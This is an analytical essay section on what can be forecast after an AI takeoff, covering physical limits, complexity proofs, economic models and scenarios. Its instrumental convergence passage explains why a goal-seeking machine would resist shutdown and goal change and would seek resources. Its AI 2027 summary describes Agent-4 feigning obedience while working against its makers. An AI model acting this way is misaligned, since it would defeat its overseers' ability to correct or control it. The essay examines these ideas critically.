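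How much warning the tests could give depends on how fast Nordhaus assumed technology would improve. Once machines do nearly all the work in his model, the economy's growth rate rises in step with the productivity of capital. If that productivity improves by 10 percent a year, growth takes about 20 years to go from 3 to 20 percent, and economists would have plenty of time to notice. If it improves by 50 percent a year, the same change takes less than five years, which is not much longer than economists sometimes need to agree that a trend in productivity has changed.

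## What can be predicted from physical limits, goals and competition?

Even if no trend survives a singularity, forecasters can still reason from things that a singularity should not change. In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, the writer Damien Broderick suggested that history might be no guide to life after the middle of the twenty-first century, except perhaps for "the austere rules of game-theory, and the remote laws of physics". Physical laws support the firmest forecasts, but nearly all of them are about what will not happen. Arguments about what superhuman minds would want, or how they would compete, produce more detailed forecasts, but their assumptions are easier to doubt.

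### How soon growth would run out of sunlight

People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, according to Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. This works out at an average of about 2×10^13 watts. Sunlight strikes the Earth at about 1.7×10^17 watts, roughly 8,700 times as much. If energy use grows at a constant rate r, the time it takes to reach a limit is

years = ln(limit ÷ present use) / ln(1 + r)

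If energy use grew 3 percent a year, it would equal all the sunlight striking the Earth in about 310 years. At 30 percent a year, it would take about 35 years.

| Energy use reaches | At 3% growth a year | At 30% growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enough to warm the Earth by 10°C through waste heat | 230 years | 26 years |
| All the sunlight striking the Earth | 310 years | 35 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 1,030 years | 120 years |
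| The output of all the stars in the Milky Way | 1,850 years | 210 years |

Growth that is ten times faster reaches each limit about nine times sooner, so the faster the economy grew in an economic singularity, the sooner that growth would end. If energy use doubled every month, in step with the kind of economy Hanson expects in the next growth mode, it would exceed all the sunlight striking the Earth in just over a year and the Sun's whole output in less than four years.

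The first row of the table matters because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so in Balbi and Lingam's simple model the warming is

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is the present average temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C), Q is the waste heat per square metre and F is the sunlight the Earth absorbs per square metre, about 238 watts. Today Q is only 0.04 watts, which warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. If people on Earth used as much energy as the incoming sunlight supplies, and got it from sources such as nuclear fusion, the average surface temperature would be about 86°C. Growth would have to stop or move into space well before then.

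The model leaves out a lot, such as changes in cloud cover, but this hardly affects the dates, which depend much more on the growth rate. Machines that gave off a tenth as much heat would postpone the 10°C warming by 78 years at 3 percent growth, and by only nine years at 30 percent. Solar power would add less heat, because much of the sunlight it collects would have warmed the ground anyway, but on Earth it can't supply more energy than arrives as sunlight. Balbi and Lingam quote the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko, who calculated in the 1960s that waste heat would rival the energy from the Sun in under two hundred years. Energy use has grown more slowly since then, which makes his date later.

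The last row of the table is physically impossible. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so nobody could be using all its stars in 1,850 years. Sandberg points out that the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time. After t years of spreading at the speed of light, that volume is therefore growing at a rate of 3/t a year, which is 3 percent after 100 years and 0.3 percent after 1,000. If the stars are evenly spread, no technology can keep a civilisation's energy supply growing at 3 percent a year for long.

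These limits apply to energy and not directly to wealth, since people could keep getting more value from each unit of energy. But if output grew at 3 percent a year for 1,000 years while energy use stayed flat, the value produced per unit of energy would have to rise about seven-trillion-fold. Energy would then be such a tiny part of the economy that one person could afford to buy all of it. Its price would presumably rise long before that, and energy would again limit growth.

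The calculation gives only the latest date at which a given rate of growth could end. Energy use could level off as early as next year for other reasons.

### How fast any computer could run

Physics also limits thinking, at least if thinking is a kind of computation. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd derived a maximum speed for a one-kilogram computer without assuming anything about its design. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E of time to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A logical operation involves such a change, so a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. A kilogram of matter contains 9×10^16 joules (E = mc²), so the maximum is 5.4×10^50 operations a second. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise this limit, because each one then has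 less energy and runs more slowly.

Kurzweil estimates that all human brains together perform 10^26 operations a second. Lloyd's limit for a single kilogram is more than a trillion trillion times higher, so it rules out almost nothing that a forecaster might want to rule out. It does show that computing power can't grow indefinitely. A current AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, which is about 119 doublings below the limit. A chip of about a kilogram would reach the limit in around 240 years if its speed doubled every two years, or in around 60 if it doubled every six months. Lloyd warns that nobody may ever build such a machine, which would have to devote its entire mass to computation.

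Ordinary computers face a tighter limit, because erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3×10^-21 joules of heat. All the energy people now use could therefore support at most 7×10^33 erasures a second. If every operation erases one bit, this is still about 70 million times Kurzweil's estimate for all human brains.

Forecasters can misjudge what a physical limit rules out, as the history of this one shows. In the 1950s von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must release this much heat. Rolf Landauer later showed that only operations that lose information must do so, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation using only operations that can be run backwards. A forecaster who relied on von Neumann's version would have wrongly ruled out computers that release less heat per operation.

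### Limits that mathematicians can prove

Michael Nielsen argued in the 1998 discussion that people can learn the limits of future technologies before they know what those technologies will be. One of his examples was a 1982 proof that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so they could have found this limit half a century earlier.

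Nielsen expected more limits to come from computer science and cited a known one involving a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. The task is to work out the output of a logic circuit from a very compressed description of it. The circuit can be exponentially larger than the description, so the work quickly becomes unmanageable. Nielsen wrote that no computer, conventional or quantum, could solve this problem efficiently, though the standard proof covers only conventional computers.

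On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-generated proofs of a new limit of this kind, VP ≠ VNP. This limit concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, or matrix. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In a larger table, each is a sum of many products, one for every way of picking one number from each row and column. The only difference is that half of the products in the determinant have a minus sign.

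This small difference greatly changes the amount of computation needed. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) explain in *VP ≠ VNP* that a computer can find the determinant of an n-by-n table using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a power of n. For the permanent, that number must grow faster than any power of n. Anthropic's proof gives the stronger result that large tables require at least 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) steps, where c is some positive constant.

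This limit applies to any future intelligence, however clever, as long as it works with additions and multiplications. But the theorem rules out very little in practice. If c were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the formula would give a minimum of about 3 million steps for a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which is only about three times the number of entries. The best known method takes around 2^1000 steps, a number with 302 digits, and the theorem doesn't show how much of this gap a better method could close.

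A second proof by OpenAI, released a day later, is much more exact. It shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million for matrices with 10,000 rows. In October, OpenAI had already found a method in which the number of operations grows as n^2.25, so no method built from the four arithmetic operations can have a lower exponent. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, point out that a method working on individual binary digits might still do better. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often told him with extreme confidence that the exponent was 2.

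Expert belief in a limit is much weaker evidence than a proof. Since 1999, many researchers had assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to determine whether n yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. The hypothesis was that the time needed must grow exponentially with n. In October 2026 OpenAI proved it false with an algorithm whose running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. Researchers had derived many other limits from the hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) notes that these may still be true, but they have lost their main support. A forecaster in 2025 might well have included some of them in a list of limits on what any superintelligence could compute quickly.

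The most famous limit of this type, P ≠ NP, is also unproved. It is the conjecture that for some problems, finding a solution is fundamentally harder than checking one. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says he is 96 percent confident in it. He had lowered his confidence from 97 to 95 percent after the exponential-time hypothesis was refuted, then raised it by one point because of VP ≠ VNP.

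Even a proof of P ≠ NP would reveal little about what superhuman machines could do, because it concerns the hardest cases of a problem. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow and Gasarch 2026) observes that programs might still work well on the cases people care about. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch 2026), Fortnow asks what, apart from breaking codes, anyone could do with a fast method for all NP problems that they can't already do by other means. Codebreaking is an important exception because it bears on whether people could keep secrets from a superintelligence. But P ≠ NP wouldn't guarantee secrecy either, because a code has to be hard to break in nearly every case, not just the worst one.

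### Steps towards almost any goal

Physical limits show what superhuman minds could not do. Forecasters may also be able to predict some of what these minds would do without knowing their goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that machines with very different goals would take many of the same steps to reach them.

Omohundro's example is a machine built only to play chess well. More computing power and energy could improve its play, so it has a reason to acquire them. It also has a reason to stop anyone from turning it off or changing its goal to playing draughts, because it would then play less chess or none at all. None of this requires a survival instinct or ill will. The same reasoning applies to a machine built to cure diseases or count grains of sand. Bostrom (2012) developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* and called it instrumental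 convergence. His list of widely useful intermediate aims includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources.

A small example shows why some steps suit most goals. Suppose a machine must choose between two doors. One leads to a single outcome, and the other leads to a room where it can choose among three different outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one the machine wants most, the second door is the better choice in three cases out of four. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alex Turner and colleagues, 2021) proves similar theorems for certain idealised environments.

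The example counts all goals equally, but developers do not choose goals at random. They might manage to build machines with goals from the minority that gaining power does not help achieve. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) found that the argument is weaker than it looks even for random goals. His calculations showed a tendency to preserve one's own desires, keep more choices open for later and leave less to chance, but no tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, including gaining resources. He concluded that these grounds for expecting a catastrophe were at best weak.

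The argument also works best for goals that are never fully satisfied. A machine whose only goal is to win today's chess game would gain little from a second power station. If other agents can fight back, trading with them may be a better plan than taking their resources.

Still, the argument depends on very little information about the machine's mind. If a machine has a large, long-term goal and can plan well, we can reasonably expect it to seek resources and try to avoid being switched off. As with Kasparov's chess, we can predict the direction but not the moves. Bostrom himself cautioned that a superintelligence might pursue these intermediate aims by methods that would not occur to us. People would most like to know what the machine would finally do with the resources, and the argument leaves that open.

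### Bostrom's attractors

In 1998 Bostrom had suggested that people might be able to predict this too. He reasoned that because people will create the first superintelligences, or perhaps become them, they should be able to influence the superintelligences' values. With very advanced technology, those minds could rearrange the world to suit their values. Each set of values therefore defines an attractor, a state towards which the world would move and which contains as much as possible of whatever those minds care about. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis because history, once on a track towards one of these states, would follow it to the end.

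If Bostrom was right, one could forecast the distant future by listing the values that influential people are likely to hold when someone builds the first superintelligence. One would then work out what the world would look like if it were arranged as well as possible according to each. He hoped this would reduce an unmanageable question to a fairly short list of conditional forecasts.

A lot depends on whether the builders give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom recognised that a superintelligence might end up with unintended values, such as wanting to turn the universe into park benches, but he thought this would take a serious mistake. By *Superintelligence* (2014), he considered such failures likely unless people first solved some very hard problems. If so, the list of attractors is no longer short, because it has to include goals that nobody holds.

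The hypothesis also assumes that the winning values require maximising something. Most people care about many things, including variety and fairness, and some would want future generations to decide for themselves. A society that acted on that last wish might never settle into a final state. Rival groups with different values might not reach one either, because they might keep bargaining or fighting. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values. This is plausible for a single machine designed to pursue a fixed goal, but less plausible for a society of many people who change.

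Bostrom admitted that even someone who knew which value would win might be unable to work out the details. If the goal were to maximize pleasure, for example, it would be very hard to calculate which arrangement of matter would produce the most.

Some forecasts hold for many attractors. A world devoted to pleasure and a world devoted to park benches would both need matter and energy. Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would start colonising space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. His forecast combines a shared intermediate aim, acquiring resources, with a physical limit, the speed of light, and is more detailed than a forecast based on either alone.

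Astronomers can test a version of this forecast by looking for other civilisations. A civilisation that used most of its galaxy's starlight would have to release the energy as waste heat, which telescopes could detect as infrared light. In 2015, Roger Griffith and colleagues reported that they had searched about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which more than 85 percent of the starlight seemed to be turned into heat. This counts against the view that superintelligence arises often and nearly always spreads as Bostrom expected. But superintelligence may be very rare, in which case the search is not evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

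### Why cheap copies would mean low wages

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed attempt to describe a society after a singularity. It assumes that engineers will learn to scan a human brain finely enough to run a working model of it on a computer, and will do so before anyone builds equally capable machines by other means. Such a model, which Hanson calls an em, would think and behave much like the person scanned. Hanson then applies standard results from economics and other fields to a world full of ems.

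His central conclusion is that competition would push ems' wages down to barely more than the cost of running them. Suppose that an em costs $1 an hour to run, including hardware, energy and cooling, and that its work earns $50 an hour. Each new copy brings in a surplus of $49 an hour, so investors have a reason to pay for more copies and ems have a reason to make them. As the number of workers grows, each additional worker adds less, because the most valuable jobs are already filled and there is less equipment to go round. Wages therefore fall until they reach about $1 an hour, when a new copy would barely cover its running costs.

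Thomas Malthus described a similar mechanism in 1798. When wages rose, more children survived, and the larger population brought wages down again. Industrial economies escaped this pattern because output grew faster than population. Hanson expects the pattern to return with ems because they can be copied so quickly.

Under the simple assumption that the wage halves each time the number of workers quadruples, bringing it down from $50 to $1 takes 2,500 times as many workers, or about 11 doublings. A human population that doubled every 25 years would need about 280 years, and new machines and inventions could raise wages much faster than the extra workers lowered them. If the number of ems doubled every month, the same increase would take less than a year.

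The derivation needs only a few very capable people to agree to a scan, and their copies to be willing to work for low pay. If everyone else refused, it would make almost no difference, because the willing people can be copied without limit. An em could live comfortably even on low pay, since life in virtual reality would cost little.

The derivation requires that nobody effectively restricts copying. A law limiting the number of ems, or a minimum wage, could keep pay well above running costs. Hanson answers that places without such laws would grow faster and come to dominate the economy. That outcome is likely if many governments compete, but a worldwide agreement or a single dominant power could prevent it.

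In the 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources or more than one agent after a singularity. If one mind controlled everything, there would be no labour market and so no wages to predict. Sandberg thought such dominance unlikely. To achieve it, the owner of a new technology would have to be far enough ahead to stop all rivals, able to detect them and willing to act despite the risk of desperate counterattacks. The United States had not managed this with nuclear weapons. The example is useful, but an intelligence explosion could give its owner a much larger lead because intelligent machines, unlike nuclear weapons, could design better versions of themselves.

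Hanson's starting assumption now looks doubtful, because capable AI has come from training neural networks rather than scanning brains. His argument about wages largely survives, since it depends on cheap copying, not on brains. If a program can do a person's job and costs $1 an hour to run, competition among its suppliers should push the price of that work towards $1 an hour. People doing the same job would have to accept similar pay or find other work. But the beneficiaries could be quite different, because an em receives a wage and may own property, whereas a program's earnings go to its owner.

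### How far the details can be trusted

Hanson also derives much more, including how ems would build their cities, form families and retire. Some of these conclusions rest partly on physics. He expects a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so a tenth of a millisecond would feel to it like a tenth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in a tenth of a millisecond, and a signal has to go both ways, so two ems could talk without a longer delay only if they were within about 15 kilometres of each other. Hanson concludes that ems would crowd into a few dense cities, which would need elaborate systems to cool so many computers.

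Critics object that such a detailed picture depends on too many uncertain steps. If a conclusion needs ten independent steps and each is 90 percent likely, the chance that all ten hold is only 35 percent. With twenty steps, it falls to 12 percent. Both figures assume that ems come first, which is also uncertain.

This is a serious problem for the book as a whole, but less so for its individual claims, because they don't all depend on one another. The conclusion about wages needs only a few steps, and it could be right even if Hanson is wrong about cities. His claims about how ems would marry or worship need many more steps, and they also assume that ems would stay psychologically similar to people today.

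Others have started from similar assumptions and reached different conclusions about what ems would be like. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, argued that employers would mostly copy the most docile and hard-working people they could find, so ems would be much more servile than Hanson describes. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) suggested that if owners could take copied minds apart and recombine the useful pieces, the most productive results might have no interest in leisure and might not even be conscious. Hanson expects ems to remain recognisably human because he thinks brains will be too complicated to redesign much at first. All three arguments rely on competition, but they differ on which kinds of mind it would favour because they make different assumptions about how easily people could select or alter minds.

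Hanson expected his detailed analysis to be a useful guide in at least 30 percent of the futures that met his main assumptions, and in at least 10 percent of all futures. These figures are low for a long and confident-sounding book, but very few writers on life after a singularity have given any.

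## What do current AI forecasts say about the years after takeoff?

Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Current models contain detailed arguments about when takeoff might begin and how fast it would go. Most stop soon after takeoff or give results for the later years that depend heavily on an assumed ceiling. Scenario writers do describe those years, but they choose how their scenarios end.

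### The returns parameter

Most of these models start from a feedback loop inside AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how AI systems that are good at AI research enlarge the research workforce, which then produces better systems. The loop doesn't need new chips, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more copies of these systems.

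Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of each unit of computing, and let R be the amount of research effort. A common equation for progress is

growth rate of S = c · R^λ / S^φ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and it is usually below 1 because they get in each other's way. The exponent φ measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. The returns parameter is r = λ/φ, which is the number of times software eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort.

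Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort grows in proportion to software. S can then replace R in the equation, and the growth rate becomes c · S^(λ−φ). If r is above 1, progress speeds up as software improves, and the equation has a finite-time singularity. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, *GATE* (2025), cites estimates of about 1.25 for the return to research in software fields such as computer vision and computer chess. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also conclude that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But 1.25 is close enough to 1 that a modest error would reverse the conclusion. The estimates also come from a time when people did the research and the number of researchers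 grew fairly steadily. An intelligence explosion would be far outside those conditions, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the return to research outside them as work still to be done.

Even an exact value of r would not determine the pace. With λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.32, r is 1.25, and each doubling takes about 95 percent as long as the last. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.8, r is also 1.25, but each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, efficiency becomes infinite after about 18 and a half years with the first pair of values and after less than eight years with the second.

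Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the same problem with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced by splitting atoms. The reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were released after a delay. Without that delay, the same k would have doubled the count every tenth of a second.

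AI research has its own delays. Eth and Davidson note that training a system from scratch takes months and testing new ideas often requires expensive experiments, though they find possible ways around both. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the length of the development cycle and includes a threshold that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. In this model, progress can pass the threshold and later fall back below it as research gets harder. If companies share their improvements, the industry can pass the threshold even when no single company would alone.

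A more basic objection is that the usual equation treats research effort as a quantity that can be added up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency (the research output from the same chips) from capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all). A company could then have millions of AI researchers and still need a more capable one for the remaining tasks.

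### What a ceiling changes

Suppose that AI capability takes 12 months to double the first time, and that each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. (With λ = 1, this corresponds to an r of about 1.5.) The first n doublings take

12 × (1 − 0.8^n) / (1 − 0.8) = 60 × (1 − 0.8^n) months

The series never exceeds 60 months, however many doublings it includes. In reality something must stop the doublings, so the table shows results for different ceilings.

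| Ceiling | Capability at the ceiling, compared with the start | Month in which it is reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 doublings | 32 times | 40 |
| 10 doublings | about 1,000 times | 54 |
| 20 doublings | about 1 million times | 59 |
| 40 doublings | about 1 trillion times | 60 |

Raising the ceiling on capability from ten doublings to forty makes the final level about a billion times higher but delays its arrival by only about six months. A forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can therefore date the end of the acceleration fairly well, but can say almost nothing about the world in month 61, because that depends on where capability stopped.

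If no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because testing a new system takes that long, the acceleration ends after 12 doublings, around month 56. Capability then doubles once a month, reaching the twenty-doubling ceiling in month 64 or the forty-doubling ceiling in month 84. The height of the ceiling affects the date more than it does without this delay, and forecasters would have more time to notice that growth was continuing.

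### Davidson's threshold and his ceiling

Tom Davidson has studied both the economic and the software versions of the question. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether gross world product might grow by more than 30 percent in a year before 2100. At that rate, the world economy would double about every two years and eight months.

Davidson argued mainly that AI could restore the feedback between output and ideas that broke when birth rates fell. More output would pay for more AI systems, which would supply ideas as a growing population once did. He also argued that many models designed to explain steady modern growth predict explosive growth once capital can replace workers well enough. He concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain. He also considered stagnation highly plausible, because fewer people might become researchers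 while ideas get harder to find.

This forecast gives a deadline for growth to cross a threshold, but it contains very little about what happens afterward. Growth of 30 percent a year would count as explosive whether it lasted three years and ended in collapse or continued for decades. Like Roodman's equation, the models behind the forecast need other information to show where growth ends.

His later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimates how much progress better software alone could produce after AI takes over AI research. It gives about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. The paper also adds a limit on software progress, and the explosion ends when software approaches the most that any program could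 do with the available chips.

Davidson estimated that limit by asking people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, then asking others to review the results. In an online discussion of the paper, he agreed that it was "totally fair" to say that the uncertainty about the limit was much larger than his simulations allowed. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. His 20 percent figure therefore rests partly on his interviewees' guesses about the limit, which data on past software progress can't correct.

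### GATE and the end of automation

In GATE, investment buys chips and research, which provide more "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better software. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of work tasks, which raises output and pays for more investment. An imaginary planner decides each year how much to consume and how much to put into ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. The standard version plans over 80 years from 2025, but the program calculates about 160 years so that the planner doesn't behave as if the world ended in year 80.

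Several of the most important features of the later decades in Epoch AI's GATE model are assumptions. One is that AI eventually automates every task, with the automated share rising steadily with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100 percent. Users can make the model's planner uncertain about this, but the true path still leads to full automation, because Epoch AI wanted to study the transition to AI that can do all economically relevant tasks. GATE can therefore show what might follow full automation, but it provides no evidence that full automation will happen.

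The feedback from software in GATE is also weaker than the estimate of 1.25 suggests, because GATE measures research in dollars and assumes that doubling spending increases effective research labour by much less than double. Its default exponents, λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.32, give returns of about 0.44. To keep progress at the same pace, research spending then has to rise almost fivefold each time software doubles in efficiency, compared with a rise of about three-quarters at returns of 1.25. The assumption about spending is defensible while companies hire human researchers, whose wages rise when more companies want them. It may be much too pessimistic once the researchers are programs that a company can copy.

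Epoch AI considers the ceiling on software improvement "highly speculative" and estimated it in three ways. From the smallest network that could recognise images, it estimated that a leading image system could have been trained with about ten billion times less computing. A comparison with how efficiently people learn gave a factor of about a trillion. Finally, given the roughly 10,000-fold improvement since 2014, Epoch AI judged that another 10,000-fold was more likely than not. GATE's default ceiling is 10,000-fold, although the accompanying explanation gives 100,000-fold. Users can choose anything from 50-fold to 100 million-fold, but even that maximum is well below the first two estimates.

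In the doubling example, GATE's lowest ceiling would end the acceleration in month 43 and its highest in month 60, with final capability two million times greater under the highest ceiling. In GATE itself, software progress slows gradually because its growth rate is proportional to the remaining distance to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale. With the default ceiling, software already grows at half its potential rate after a hundredfold improvement.

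The limit on chips has a firmer basis. Epoch AI multiplied the best energy efficiency it thinks ordinary chips could reach by 1 percent of the sunlight that strikes the Earth in a year. The result is about a billion times the computing capacity that GATE's initial yearly spending on chips could buy. The efficiency figure comes from physics and engineering, but the 1 percent is a judgment about how much heat people would tolerate, and it would not apply to chips in space.

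Models like GATE often predict that growth will level off at a high rate after full automation. To see why, suppose that each dollar of machinery produces 50 cents of output a year, owners reinvest half of that output, and 6.5 percent of the machinery wears out each year. The stock of machinery then grows by 18.5 percent a year, and so does output. This rate stays the same from year to year and rises only if machinery becomes more productive.

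GATE leaves out the main way that might happen, which is for AI to speed up technological progress outside AI. Epoch AI explains that including this effect would often produce hyperbolic growth and unlimited future consumption, which the model's planner could not handle. Epoch AI wants to add the effect later and check whether growth still levels off. Until then, the steady growth rate after automation is mostly a consequence of what the model leaves out.

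### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. AI systems learn to do the company's coding and then its research, and several milestones toward superintelligence arrive within months of each other in 2027. The fourth generation, Agent-4, pretends to obey its makers while working against them.

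For each step between milestones, AI 2027 estimates how long human researchers would need without help from AI, then divides that by how much the AI of the time would speed up research. The last step, to full superintelligence, would take people about 95 years. With research moving 250 to 2,000 times faster, it would take between a few weeks and a few months. Nobody has measured either the 95 years or the speed-up, so the rapid pace at the end of 2027 reflects judgment far more than data.

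The story then has two endings. In one, a committee at OpenBrain decides to keep racing against China, and within a few years AI kills almost everyone and goes on to build rings of satellites around the Sun. In the other, the committee slows down, the company builds AI that it can supervise, and people become extremely rich, though a small group holds a great deal of power. The catastrophic ending came first, and the second was added to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

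The two endings of AI 2027 follow from the same model of research progress and differ because of a vote, so a reader who accepted every calculation in the supplements still couldn't work out which to expect. AI 2027 acknowledges that its forecast is much less reliable after 2026, partly because AI's effects on the world would start to compound in 2027. Writing out the later years can still be useful because it exposes gaps that a summary would hide. For example, the scenario had to specify what Agent-4 wants and why it waits before acting. But the details about the 2030s are no better supported than many alternatives would be.

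The same group has since revised its dates several times. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. Another update in 2026 moved the dates slightly earlier.

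These revisions are partly based on evidence, because the model uses METR's measurements of task length to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project said that another year of data should normally narrow the range of likely dates but could widen it if progress looked slow. The likely date would then move into years when chips and the human workforce were growing more slowly, which would spread the probability over a longer period.

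No comparable evidence exists for what comes later. The last milestone in the model is superintelligence, which the group defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model can estimate when that milestone will be reached, but it has no variable for what such an AI does next. The group had published another scenario, *AI 2040*, by August 2026, when the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) came out. A scenario set further in the future lets its authors start guessing later, but they still have to guess.

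### Abundance and extinction on one chart

In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (2025), Wynne and Derr, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, graph American output per person since 1870 and extend it to 2050 under several scenarios. Output rises almost vertically in the scenario where machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends, and falls to zero in the one where machines become hostile and people die out.

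Wynne and Derr labelled both lines hypothetical and saw little evidence for giving either much weight. They preferred a scenario in which AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years. Output per person in 2050 would then be about 3 percent, or a few thousand dollars, higher than without AI's contribution. The historical trend of 1.9 percent growth a year would alone raise output per person by over 60 percent by 2050.

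Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complained that neither of the chart's extreme lines came from a model, a regression "or even a spreadsheet". He is right. The ordinary line extends 150 years of data, and the preferred one uses the low end of a range that Goldman Sachs economists had published, but the extreme lines only illustrate scenarios that the text describes in a couple of sentences. Because the extreme lines look like the others, the chart could mislead someone who saw it without the text.

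The abundance line also raises a measurement problem. Gross domestic product values goods at their prices, so free goods add nothing to it. If machines made nearly everything free, the remaining economy might consist mainly of things that are still scarce, such as land or time with a famous person. Measured output could then grow much less than people's wellbeing, so a forecast of life after scarcity would need another measure.

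### What the last human tasks are worth

Many economists doubt that growth would accelerate as much as AI researchers expect, even if AI becomes very capable. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to "weak links", tasks that hold back production because other tasks cannot replace them. According to Coey, a 2026 paper on such bottlenecks by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti suggests that output would be about 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable sometime after 2100.

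Suppose an economy consists only of equally important labour tasks. Machines do a share *a* of them in unlimited amounts at no cost, and the number of people doing each of the other tasks stays the same. Under GATE's default setting for how well tasks substitute for each other, bottlenecks then limit output to (1 − *a*)^(−1.54) times its original level.

| Tasks that machines do without limit | Highest possible output, compared with the start |
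| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 35 times |
| 99% | about 1,200 times |
| 100% | no limit |

Infinite progress in half of all tasks would less than triple output. Automating the last few percent raises output far more, and at 100 percent the bottleneck is gone. People whose jobs disappeared could also move into the remaining tasks, which at 90 percent automation would raise the maximum from 35 times to about 350 times. The two sides can draw opposite conclusions from the same equation because economists who study past automation see that some tasks have always remained, while AI researchers who expect machines to do everything a person can do are considering 100 percent automation.

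How tasks combine can matter more than how many of them AI automates. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* presents a model in which automating 13 percent of tasks is enough for fully explosive growth, and automating 8 percent doubles the long-run growth rate. The model assumes that a large enough increase in one task can always make up for a shortage in another. According to the column, this assumption rules out bottlenecks, and with bottlenecks the growth caused by AI would trail off. Jones and Tonetti reject the assumption, so a forecaster has to settle that disagreement before using either result.

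Some tasks may also stay human because people want them to. GATE's documentation mentions laws that could reserve work for lawyers or judges, and customers may prefer a human nurse or musician even if a machine performs equally well. A law can keep a task human however capable AI becomes, but only while voters or rulers support it, so predicting how long the bottleneck lasts means predicting politics. A preference for human musicians would limit growth less than a shortage of human engineers, because work such as building a power station doesn't depend on music.

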